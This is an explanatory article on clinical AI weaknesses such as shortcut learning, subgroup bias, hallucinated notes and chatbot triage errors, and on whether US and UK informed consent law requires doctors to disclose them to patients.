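# What a clinical AI assistant should tell patients about its known weaknesses

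## What is a clinical AI assistant, and what is a known failure mode?

A clinical AI assistant is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform, draft or make a decision in a patient's care. Its user may be a clinician or the patient. The term covers both a program that flags a suspected bleed on a brain scan and a chatbot that explains a blood test. Many of these systems have weaknesses that their makers or outside researchers have documented, such as missing disease more often in some patients than in others. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers disagree about whether patients should hear about these weaknesses, and from whom.

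In a hypothetical consultation, a 58-year-old woman asks her family doctor about a dark spot on her scalp. He photographs it with a device whose software rates the spot "low risk". In the maker's test report, which the doctor skimmed a year ago, the software flagged 90% of melanomas on the trunk and limbs but only 60% of those on the scalp. He tells the woman that the spot looks harmless and that she should return if it changes, but he doesn't mention the software or its lower detection rate on the scalp.

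The spot may well be harmless, but the maker knew something that could affect what she did next, such as asking for a specialist's opinion, and no one told her. Should someone have told her, and if so, who, when and in what words? The American Medical Association (AMA), a national physicians' body, at least expects doctors to know about such limits. Its *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) advises dermatologists to confirm whether a skin-cancer imaging tool is suitable for every part of the body, including the scalp.

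### The systems in use in 2026

It makes sense to sort clinical AI assistants by who reads their output, because that reader is the first person who could notice a weakness or pass on a warning.

Image readers send their output to a specialist, usually a radiologist. They make up most of the AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries on the agency's list in September 2026, 76% of them in radiology. According to the AMA's guide, the most common kind in US radiology only prioritizes scans for review. It moves a scan with a suspected hemorrhage up the radiologist's worklist and sends an alert, but it marks nothing on the image, and a physician must still review the scan.

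Risk scores appear in the electronic health record, where ward staff see a number or an alert about a patient who may deteriorate or return after discharge. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyzed a national survey for the federal health-technology office. They found that 71% of US hospitals used such predictive tools in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in a multi-hospital system had them, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

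Note-writing tools record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the visit note, which the clinician is supposed to check. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals using records from Epic, the largest US vendor, had adopted these tools by June 2025. That count includes every hospital whose parent system had begun to install a tool, so actual use was probably lower. Hospitals have also added other text-generating software to their records systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* cites a survey in which 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into their records in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

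Language-model advisers answer clinicians' typed questions. The best figures on them concern OpenEvidence, a chatbot for medical professionals. A *JAMA* study, summarized in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, followed 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used it. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians sent 270 million queries in that time. Just over half (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably less able to spot a wrong answer. The company told NBC News, for *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, that about 65% of US doctors had used the service in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters. Clinicians also consult general-purpose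 models. Spichak notes in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that there is a shortage of independent evidence on whether either specialist or general-purpose models improve patients' outcomes.

Surveys cover more kinds of AI than one platform's records can, but their headline numbers can mislead. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, reports "awareness or use" of AI among 81% of physicians. That figure includes 9% who are unsure which applications their practice offers, so the 72% who use at least one of 17 listed applications is the better estimate of use. The most common application was summarizing research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. Use has probably grown since then. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture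 in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a November survey by Doximity, an online network for physicians, in which more than half of physicians used AI every day.

Patients read health chatbots' answers themselves. Michigan Public (2026) describes people asking ChatGPT about their symptoms, which can take far more questions than a hurried doctor can. US law now gives patients immediate online access to test results and clinical notes, and Scientific American reports that many ask a chatbot to explain the jargon. Patients seldom tell their doctors. In the AMA's survey, 30% of physicians believed that most of their patients used AI, while 8% said most of their patients had told them so.

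A few systems act with so little supervision that no one may read their output. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced the first state-approved US program in which an AI system takes part in decisions to renew prescriptions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The program covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension and depression, and physicians review the output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). IT Brief UK reports that once the system has passed this early phase for a category of medicine, it sends the renewals it approves straight to the pharmacy without clinician review. The program excludes pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injectables.

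### Measures of accuracy

Most disputes about disclosure involve a few statistical terms, which the family doctor's device can illustrate. Suppose it rates 1,000 spots, 20 of which are melanomas.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a tool flags. At 90% sensitivity, the device flags 18 of the melanomas and misses 2. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. At 90% specificity, it clears 882 of the 980 harmless spots and raises 98 false alarms. A developer can usually raise one and lower the other by moving the alarm threshold. For emergency triage, where a missed case may be fatal, the AMA's guide favors sensitivity despite the extra false alarms.

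A patient with a result in hand wants to know something else, namely how likely the result is to be right. Predictive value gives the answer. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease (here 18 of 116, or about 16%), and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not (882 of 884). Both depend on how common the disease is. For sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $p$,

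$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}.$$

In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 spots are melanomas, the same device would have a positive predictive value of 69%. A family doctor who applies that figure to their own patients will greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged spot is melanoma.

The same arithmetic applies to the scalp result. If sensitivity falls to 60% and nothing else changes, the device misses 8 melanomas instead of 2, and the woman's chance of having cancer despite a "low risk" result rises from about 0.2% to 0.9%. That is four times as high but still below 1%, so reasonable people could disagree about whether she needed to hear it.

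Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. If the device gives 100 spots a 10% chance of being cancer, about 10 should turn out to be cancer. If 25 do, its percentages are too low.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Suppose the sickest patients in a hospital all go through one scanner, which prints its own mark on each image. A model trained on those images may associate the mark with illness and then fail at a hospital whose scanners print no mark.

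A subgroup performance gap is a difference in accuracy between groups of patients, for example by sex, age, skin tone, language or hospital. The AMA's guide describes a primary-care tool that estimates the risk of hospitalization. If its developers trained it on older adults with several chronic conditions, its estimates for other patients may be biased, and clinicians may overlook complications.

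Performance drift is a change in a tool's accuracy after it goes into use, caused by changes in patients, equipment or medical practice. For example, a score that relies on a blood test may become less accurate when the laboratory switches to a new analyzer.

### Known failures, chance errors and undiscovered weaknesses

On the trunk and limbs, the device misses one melanoma in ten, and nobody can predict which one. This is ordinary random error. A doctor can tell patients the rate, but it is the same for all of them, so it gives no patient a particular reason to doubt their own result.

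A known failure mode is a type of error that someone has documented, in the product or in others of its type, and can describe before it harms the next patient. Here the errors cluster under a recognizable condition, so a doctor who sees that the spot is on the scalp can arrange a biopsy. Documentation for the type matters most with language models. Many of them are known to fabricate information, so a hospital that buys a new one has reason to expect fabrication before anyone has observed it in that product.

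A maker can't warn of a weakness that nobody has found, but it can say what it hasn't tested, such as how the assistant performs with children. A maker's failure to do so is a poor sign. The AMA's guide lists a lack of information on "known failure modes" among the things that call for further inquiry, along with any claim of "no notable biases" that comes without results for subgroups.

Weaknesses become known as people check for them, and people check unevenly. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive tools in 2024 had evaluated at least some of them for bias, but only 57% had evaluated all or most. About a fifth of respondents did not know. These figures are self-reported, come from a survey that about half of hospitals answered, and do not measure how thorough any check was. One party may also know about a weakness when another does not, as when the maker knew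 the scalp figure but the doctor, for practical purposes, did not.

### Three levels of disclosure

"Transparency" is too vague to describe what the woman on the examination table missed. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word can mean anything from the origin of a model's data to the disclosure of its limits. For patients, three levels of transparency are worth distinguishing.

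*Use disclosure* means telling someone that AI is being used: "I had a computer program rate this photograph." *Limitation disclosure* means telling them how and for whom the system is known to fail: "The program misses more melanomas on the scalp than elsewhere." A *case-level warning* applies a known weakness to this particular patient or output: "Your spot is on the scalp, so I don't put much weight on the program's answer, and I would like a dermatologist to look at it."

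Each level requires more of the doctor than the one before. For a use disclosure, he only needs to know that he switched the device on. For a limitation disclosure, he must have read the test report, and for a case-level warning, he must also remember the report at the right moment and recognize that it applies to the patient. A use disclosure alone would have done little for this woman, since it would have given her no reason to doubt the result.

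Even at the lowest level, it is unclear what counts as using AI in a patient's care. *Disclosure Without Control*, a commentary by an American physician (Ashoo, 2026), starts with a doctor who asks an AI search tool a general question about treatment, enters nothing about the patient, and acts on the answer. Doctors have long relied on computer readings of heart tracings and automatic drug-interaction alerts without mentioning them. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap Ashoo describes between physicians' reported use of AI and the 16% of US adults who say a provider has ever used it in their care.

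### How information reaches the patient

News of a weakness usually has to pass from the maker to the hospital, then to the clinician, and then to the patient, and it can stop at any step.

The maker tests the tool and writes up the results, often in a model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Someone at the hospital then has to read the card and check the tool on local patients. In the survey that Chang and colleagues analyzed, 80% of hospitals with predictive tools got at least some of them from their health records vendor, and 74% made more than one internal group responsible for evaluation, most often a special committee or the heads of departments. Larger hospitals and members of hospital systems were more likely to evaluate accuracy and bias locally. A patient at a small independent hospital is therefore less likely to encounter a predictive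 tool, but any tool she does encounter is more likely to have gone unchecked there.

Clinicians come next, and many are poorly prepared to pass anything on. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 27% of physicians had received no training in AI from any source, and only 11% of those with some training had received a lot. Physicians also ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear rules on liability came first, and further requirements to disclose AI use to patients came last. This suggests that few doctors will press for disclosure, though it does not show that they think patients are owed none, because the ranking was only about trust and adoption. A doctor who uses a language-model adviser on a personal phone may also bypass the hospital's checks.

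More recently, patients have also begun to use assistants directly. When someone asks a chatbot about a spot on her scalp, no clinician reviews the answer before she acts on it, so any warning has to be in the answer itself. Direct use has one advantage over relying on a busy doctor to remember a test report. If the developers have supplied the scalp figure, the chatbot can attach a warning whenever a user mentions the scalp. Reproducing the model card on the screen would be a poor substitute for that warning. Bjelogrlic and colleagues write that patients' idea of enough transparency "rarely matches a model card".

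## What weaknesses have been documented in clinical AI?

The chatbot in that example could warn about the scalp only because someone had measured how well the software worked there. Since about 2018, researchers have published many such measurements, first of image readers and risk scores and more recently of language models. Patients could use some of these findings more easily than others. A doctor can see that a spot is on the scalp, but with several weaknesses found in language models, nothing shows which answers are wrong.

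### How a shortcut forms

Developers train an image reader by giving a neural network thousands of images, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors on those labels. The algorithm does not distinguish signs of disease from anything else that tends to appear with a label. If a scanner's mark predicts pneumonia, the algorithm will adjust the network to respond to the mark, because doing so reduces errors. The mark may also be easier to detect than a faint shadow on the lung.

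Developers then test the network on images that they held back from training. These usually come from the same hospitals, where the mark predicts pneumonia just as well, so the shortcut raises the test score and the test doesn't reveal the problem.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that a model was less accurate on chest X-rays from a hospital system it had not been trained on. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% in an Indiana hospital system. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. A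 network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but 0.815 on the images from Indiana.

The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Its score on the pooled images was higher than either because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH, so the hospital strongly predicted whether an image showed pneumonia. Ranking patients only by hospital scored 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

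Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets of equal size in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia, varying only how the cases were split between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When the two sites had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well on Indiana data as on data from the sites it was trained on. When one site's rate was ten times the other's, the network's score on data from the training sites rose, but its Indiana score did not. This is good evidence for the explanation, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia images.

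Models built to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays were a more extreme case. Developers had often taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their healthy images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Simpler networks did no better. When the researchers took a positive and a negative image and swapped the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell for the positive image and rose for the negative one.

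DeGrave and colleagues found that testing a model at another hospital, the usual remedy, can miss some shortcuts. Their networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If hospitals everywhere tend to X-ray their sickest patients in bed, from the front, a model can use the beam's direction as a shortcut and still pass an outside test. A maker's report of good results at several hospitals is therefore reassuring but doesn't rule out shortcuts.

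Both of those studies used research models, but a tool on the European market had a similar problem with the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of the tool on 130 moles and melanomas, photographed with and without ink. The tool wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles without ink and 58 with it, so its specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. Cropping the ink out of the pictures raised specificity to 97.2%. The probable cause is that doctors mark suspicious spots before removing them, so ink was common in the training images of melanomas.

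Sensitivity to ink is an unusually easy weakness to disclose because anyone can see the ink and avoid it. A doctor who had circled the woman's spot before photographing it could tell her that the ink might have caused a false alarm.

These early networks are outdated, and their scores don't describe current products. The mechanism is firmly established for systems that learn from labeled examples, but the particular cues depend on the product and its training data. A related weakness, which matters for anyone who photographs a mole with a phone, appears when the type of picture changes. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, a 2025 study, compared images taken through a skin magnifier with ordinary close-up photographs of the same 350 lesions. The network, trained on magnified images, missed 8 of 106 melanomas in the magnified images and 38 of 106 in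 the close-ups.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a manufacturer has looked for such problems. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, a 2026 opinion piece by a company founder, cites an analysis of the public summaries that manufacturers file for the FDA's most common clearance route. Most of these summaries lacked details of the study design, the sample size or the patients' demographics.

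### Why accuracy differs between groups

A clinical AI can perform worse on some groups of patients because its training data has too few examples of them. Training reduces the average error, and a group that supplies 2% of the images contributes about 2% of that average, so the model can do badly on the group with little effect on its overall score. A small group also provides few test cases, so the developer may not notice the problem.

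Biased reference labels cause a different problem, which more data of the same kind won't fix. The best-known example is a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that its developers had trained it to predict health costs as a stand-in for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the score rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The score predicted costs accurately, so testing it against its own labels would not have revealed the bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, uses a similar case to show how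 choosing a cost-based label can build existing inequities into predictions.

Different disease rates can create a gap even with plenty of data and correct labels. Suppose a disease is rarer among young women in the training data. A network that can recognize age and sex from an image may use them as a shortcut, much as it can use the hospital, and lower its score for every young woman, including those who have the disease. If the hospital uses one alarm threshold for everyone, the network will miss more of the sick young women.

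In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) measured how often a neural network labeled sick patients "no finding". They used three large collections of chest X-rays and a combination of several sources. The rate was higher for groups such as women, Black patients and patients on Medicaid, and higher still for patients in more than one such group, such as Hispanic women. Software had extracted many of the reference labels from radiologists' written reports, so errors in the labels may account for part of the gap.

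Engineers can reduce these gaps during training, for example by penalizing a network for encoding a patient's race or sex. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested such corrections in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, including on six chest X-ray collections from around the world. The corrections worked on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest at new hospitals. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer there.

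A hospital can't safely tell its patients that a product is fair just because the maker corrected it elsewhere. Gaps in performance between patient groups are well established for image readers as a class, but their size and even their direction depend on the product and the hospital. A new version or a change in the hospital's patients may reduce a gap, so a figure for one group needs a date, a place and a version number.

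### How a patient's identity and writing style change a language model's advice

A question typed into a language model can include far more information about a patient than an image does, such as her income, housing and sexuality. Any of these details can affect the answer, as can her spelling mistakes.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest test of stated demographics. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised low-income patients to have no further tests. According to the *AI health literacy* review, the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+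 groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. The models also directed Black and unhoused patients toward urgent care or invasive procedures more often than the reference group.

In an earlier, smaller version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested eight open models and one proprietary one on 500 cases. All nine showed significant biases, regardless of size, which suggests that the problem was not limited to particular products. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, found biases by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, though these varied by model and task. Qwen, for example, gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication.

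These results are strong evidence of a weakness in this class of models, at least those from 2024 and early 2025, but weaker evidence of harm. With more than a million outputs, even small differences are statistically significant. Some background facts can also be a legitimate reason for different care, since a patient without a home may find it hard to rest or return the next day. A sixfold difference in mental health referrals, or fewer scans for poorer patients with identical symptoms, is much harder to defend. The Mount Sinai researchers call their results a snapshot.

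It is harder for patients to change how they write than to leave out their income. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered just over 200 patient messages in nine ways without changing the medical facts. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, put the text in all capitals or all lowercase, made the tone uncertain or dramatic, and swapped or removed the patient's gender. They gave the messages to GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, and recorded whether each answer advised home care, a visit to a clinician or the use of another clinical resource.

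Language models often give different answers to the same message, so the researchers first measured how much the advice varied when the message was unchanged. Beyond that normal variation, the advice about home care changed in another 7.3% of cases on average, and in 12.9% when the tone was dramatic. The changes were often dangerous. Mistaken advice to stay at home, as judged against clinicians' answers, rose by about 4 percentage points. Women received more of these errors than men under most of the alterations.

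In a separate test with 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases, some presented as conversations with a simulated patient, diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points.

Gourabathina and colleagues note that overall accuracy on the patient messages barely changed even as errors that reduced care became more common. A developer who checks only overall accuracy would miss the problem. The study is limited by its use of the smaller Llama model both to write four of the nine kinds of alteration and to classify all of the treatment advice, and by having clinicians' answers for only 60% to 80% of the cases.

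This finding would be hard to turn into a useful warning. The researchers say that they aimed to show that answers change, and that no particular alteration will reliably push advice in one direction. An assistant could truthfully say that its advice may depend on how a question is written, but a worried person with poor spelling would learn very little about her own answer. She could ask again in different words, but if the advice changed, she would still have to decide which answer to believe.

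Other irrelevant text can have similar effects. In a study Mount Sinai announced in November 2026, drug advertisements influenced models' treatment recommendations. Sensitivity to irrelevant context therefore appears to be a lasting weakness of language models, though the percentages for GPT-4 and Llama 3 are little use for judging the models that have replaced them.

### Right answers without the image, and invented notes

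Many language models now accept images, and their scores on medical image questions have risen quickly. Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested what those scores measure by removing the images from six common benchmarks. Six leading models, including GPT-5, still often chose the right answer. The question's wording may reveal the answer, or the question may have appeared in the model's training data. Small changes to the prompt could also reverse an answer, and the models sometimes gave convincing but incorrect explanations.

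This shortcut is a flaw in the test as much as in the model. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model reads scans well, though the finding doesn't prove that the model ignores a real patient's scan. The finding is well supported for the models and benchmarks tested, and anyone can repeat the check on a new release by deleting the images. Until someone does, a higher score on the same benchmark doesn't show that the weakness is gone.

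Note-writing tools fail differently, by inventing content or omitting what was said. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of generated notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%. They rated 44% of the inventions as major, meaning the error could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

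If 1.47% of sentences contain an invention, the share of notes containing at least one is much higher. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing one ($1 - 0.9853^{30}$). Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the true share of affected notes would be lower, but still far above 1.47%. Other published rates use different units. The Regulatory Review piece gives a range of 8% to 20% for language models in clinical decision support but doesn't describe the tasks or models behind it, so that range can't be compared directly with the figure for notes.

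Language models as a class fabricate information, and this is among their best-established weaknesses. The rate depends heavily on the model, the vendor's instructions and the type of consultation, so it can change with any update. Patients are unusually well placed to catch these errors because they were at the consultation and can now read their notes online, and telling them about this weakness would give them a reason to check.

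### Wrong triage by consumer chatbots

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and a person alone at home with a chatbot may act on its decision immediately. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. In February, researchers at Mount Sinai published a safety evaluation of it, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the first independent one.

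The researchers wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine and ran each under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. Three physicians independently assigned each case to one of four levels: non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the chatbot did well at the two middle levels. But it rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent.

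Part of this pattern follows from the scale. Emergencies are at the top and non-urgent cases at the bottom, so a chatbot can only err by underestimating the first and overestimating the second. A chatbot that tended to choose the middle levels would produce the same pattern. The missed emergencies were still dangerous, and included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and a patient going into respiratory failure.

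DHInsights reports that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but had trouble when the danger was less obvious. In some answers, it identified the dangerous finding in its explanation but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A frightened reader might read only the recommendation and miss the contradiction.

The study also makes the evidence on demographic bias less clear. Some of the 16 conditions changed the patient's race or gender, and these changes made no significant difference, according to latestnewstodays' *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*. Newer systems may have less of this bias, or 60 cases may have been too few to detect it, since the earlier study had 1,000 cases and tested many more backgrounds. Either way, it would be wrong to tell users of ChatGPT Health that research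 has shown it to be racially biased.

These triage figures come from one product in its first weeks, and OpenAI may have changed it since. Other chatbots also give poor advice. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, describes a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". The two studies used different questions and counted different errors, so they agree only that serious mistakes were common.

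### The gap between a model alone and a model with a user

In the ChatGPT Health study, doctors wrote the cases, so the chatbot received a clear account of the symptoms. Real patients leave things out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that measured how much this matters, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a scenario, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, then chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

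When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

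In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because users described their symptoms incompletely. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message lacked necessary details. Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and the conditions users chose were correct only slightly more often.

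The models also made their own mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

This study has the strongest design of the chatbot studies because it was randomized and preregistered. Its participants acted out scenarios, though, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it less well. The three models are also old now. A newer model that asks better questions could recover some of the lost information, but it would have more trouble with the later step, when someone without medical training has to judge a list of possible diagnoses.

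An accuracy figure for the model alone would therefore mislead a patient even if it were correct and current. On their own, these models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people who used them did so only about a third of the time. This weakness arises from the interaction between model and user, so neither the maker's benchmark nor a review of the model's answers would reveal it. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, but the simulations predicted the human results poorly.

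### How findings go stale

A documented weakness describes a particular version of a tool at a particular time. An old finding may still be accurate for an image reader that a hospital installed three years ago and never updated, but even then the tool's accuracy can drift as patients and equipment change. The Regulatory Review piece warns that clinical AI "may fail quietly, over months" after clearance.

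Chatbots change much faster than journals publish. Bean and colleagues submitted their manuscript in May 2025, and the journal accepted it that October. Companies released several generations of models around the time it appeared. A provider may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Even with the same model, the vendor's hidden instructions can alter the results. In October 2026, Mount Sinai announced a study in which safety prompts helped models make safer clinical choices.

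Outdated findings can lead patients to trust a chatbot too little or too much. A patient who hears that a chatbot misses half of all emergencies may ignore a newer version when it correctly tells her to go to the hospital. If the maker announces it has fixed the problem, she may trust a version nobody outside the company has tested. An old finding is best used as a reason to repeat the test, more urgently if many products have shown the same weakness.

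Some tests are quick enough to repeat for every release. Gourabathina and colleagues estimate that anyone with three high-end graphics processors could reproduce all of their experiments in under eight days. A vendor could run the same altered messages through each new version before releasing it and publish the results with the version number. The experiment by Bean and colleagues can't be repeated quickly, because it needed more than a thousand people and simulated patients were a poor substitute. Information about how a chatbot performs with real users is therefore likely to be the most out of date, although it is probably what patients most need to know.

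## Does informed consent law require doctors to disclose an AI tool's weaknesses?

Informed consent law in the United States probably doesn't require doctors to disclose an AI tool's weaknesses in most cases, though no court appears to have ruled on the question. Judges developed this law mainly in cases where a doctor had not warned a patient about a risk of surgery. A weakness in software that helped the doctor choose the operation is less directly connected to the operation than such a risk. Still, some weaknesses resemble what courts already expect doctors to disclose, and more closely than the mere use of AI does.

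If the spot on the woman's scalp turned out to be melanoma, she could sue the family doctor for ordinary malpractice, claiming that he had examined her carelessly. In a consent claim, she would instead argue that she lacked the facts to decide for herself. A doctor can lose such a claim even if his advice was competent, but hers would be difficult because he proposed no treatment for her to accept or refuse.

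### What a patient has to prove

A US informed consent claim is a form of negligence claim. The patient must prove that the doctor had a duty to disclose a risk and failed to do so, that the risk occurred and injured the patient, and that a warning would likely have changed the decision. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that an emergency can excuse a doctor from disclosing risks, and that some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures. In those states, the woman with the spot would have no consent claim.

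About half of states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would have told the patient, a standard the Kansas Supreme Court set out in *Natanson v. Kline* in 1960. The rest require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would have wanted to know. The leading case for that standard is *Canterbury v. Spence*, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1972. In that case, a surgeon had operated on a young man's back without warning him of a risk of paralysis.

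The *Canterbury* court gave several reasons for not letting doctors set the disclosure standard. It doubted that they had any shared custom about what to disclose, and it feared that judges would mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of silence. It also thought that a professional standard would hand the patient's decision to the profession. Under the court's own test, doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that would probably affect whether a reasonable patient in the same situation chose to have the treatment. Severity counts as well as probability, so even a very small chance of death may be material. Doctors don't have to list every remote risk, or dangers that most people already know about.

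The court also made these claims hard to win. An injured patient will nearly always say, and may sincerely believe, that a warning would have changed their decision. The judges therefore asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided if warned, and they put the burden of proof on the patient.

### The standard in the United Kingdom

British courts relied on professional opinion until the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through her pelvis. Her doctor did not routinely warn diabetic women of this because she thought the risk of grave harm to the baby was very small and that women who were warned would choose a caesarean, which she considered against their interests. The baby was born with serious disabilities.

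The court ruled for Montgomery. It defined a material risk much as the *Canterbury* court had, but added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. It said that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material. Montgomery had unusually good evidence of causation, because the doctor herself believed that a warning would have led to a caesarean.

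Eight years later, the UK Supreme Court limited the duty in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A 39-year-old man had died after a cardiologist decided against anti-inflammatory drugs and did not mention them to him. The judges held that professional opinion determines which alternatives are reasonable enough to discuss. If ten treatments are possible and a doctor rules out six, with the support of a responsible body of medical opinion, the doctor has to tell the patient only about the other four. One of the court's reasons was that a broader duty would bombard patients with information.

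*McCulloch* could weaken many British claims about AI. A patient might argue that the doctor should have offered to have a human specialist give a scan a second reading. If responsible doctors would consider a second reading unnecessary, the doctor probably had no duty to mention it. The court's example also begins after the doctor has made a diagnosis, and much clinical AI is used before then. *Montgomery* would still apply to the risks of whatever treatment the doctor then recommended.

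### Cohen's analogies

None of these cases involved AI, so Cohen looked for the closest precedents. The simplest comparison is with the other things that influence a doctor's advice, such as journal articles, lectures and past patients. No court expects a doctor to list these. If AI is just another input, a patient has no more right to be told about it than about a textbook the doctor has read.

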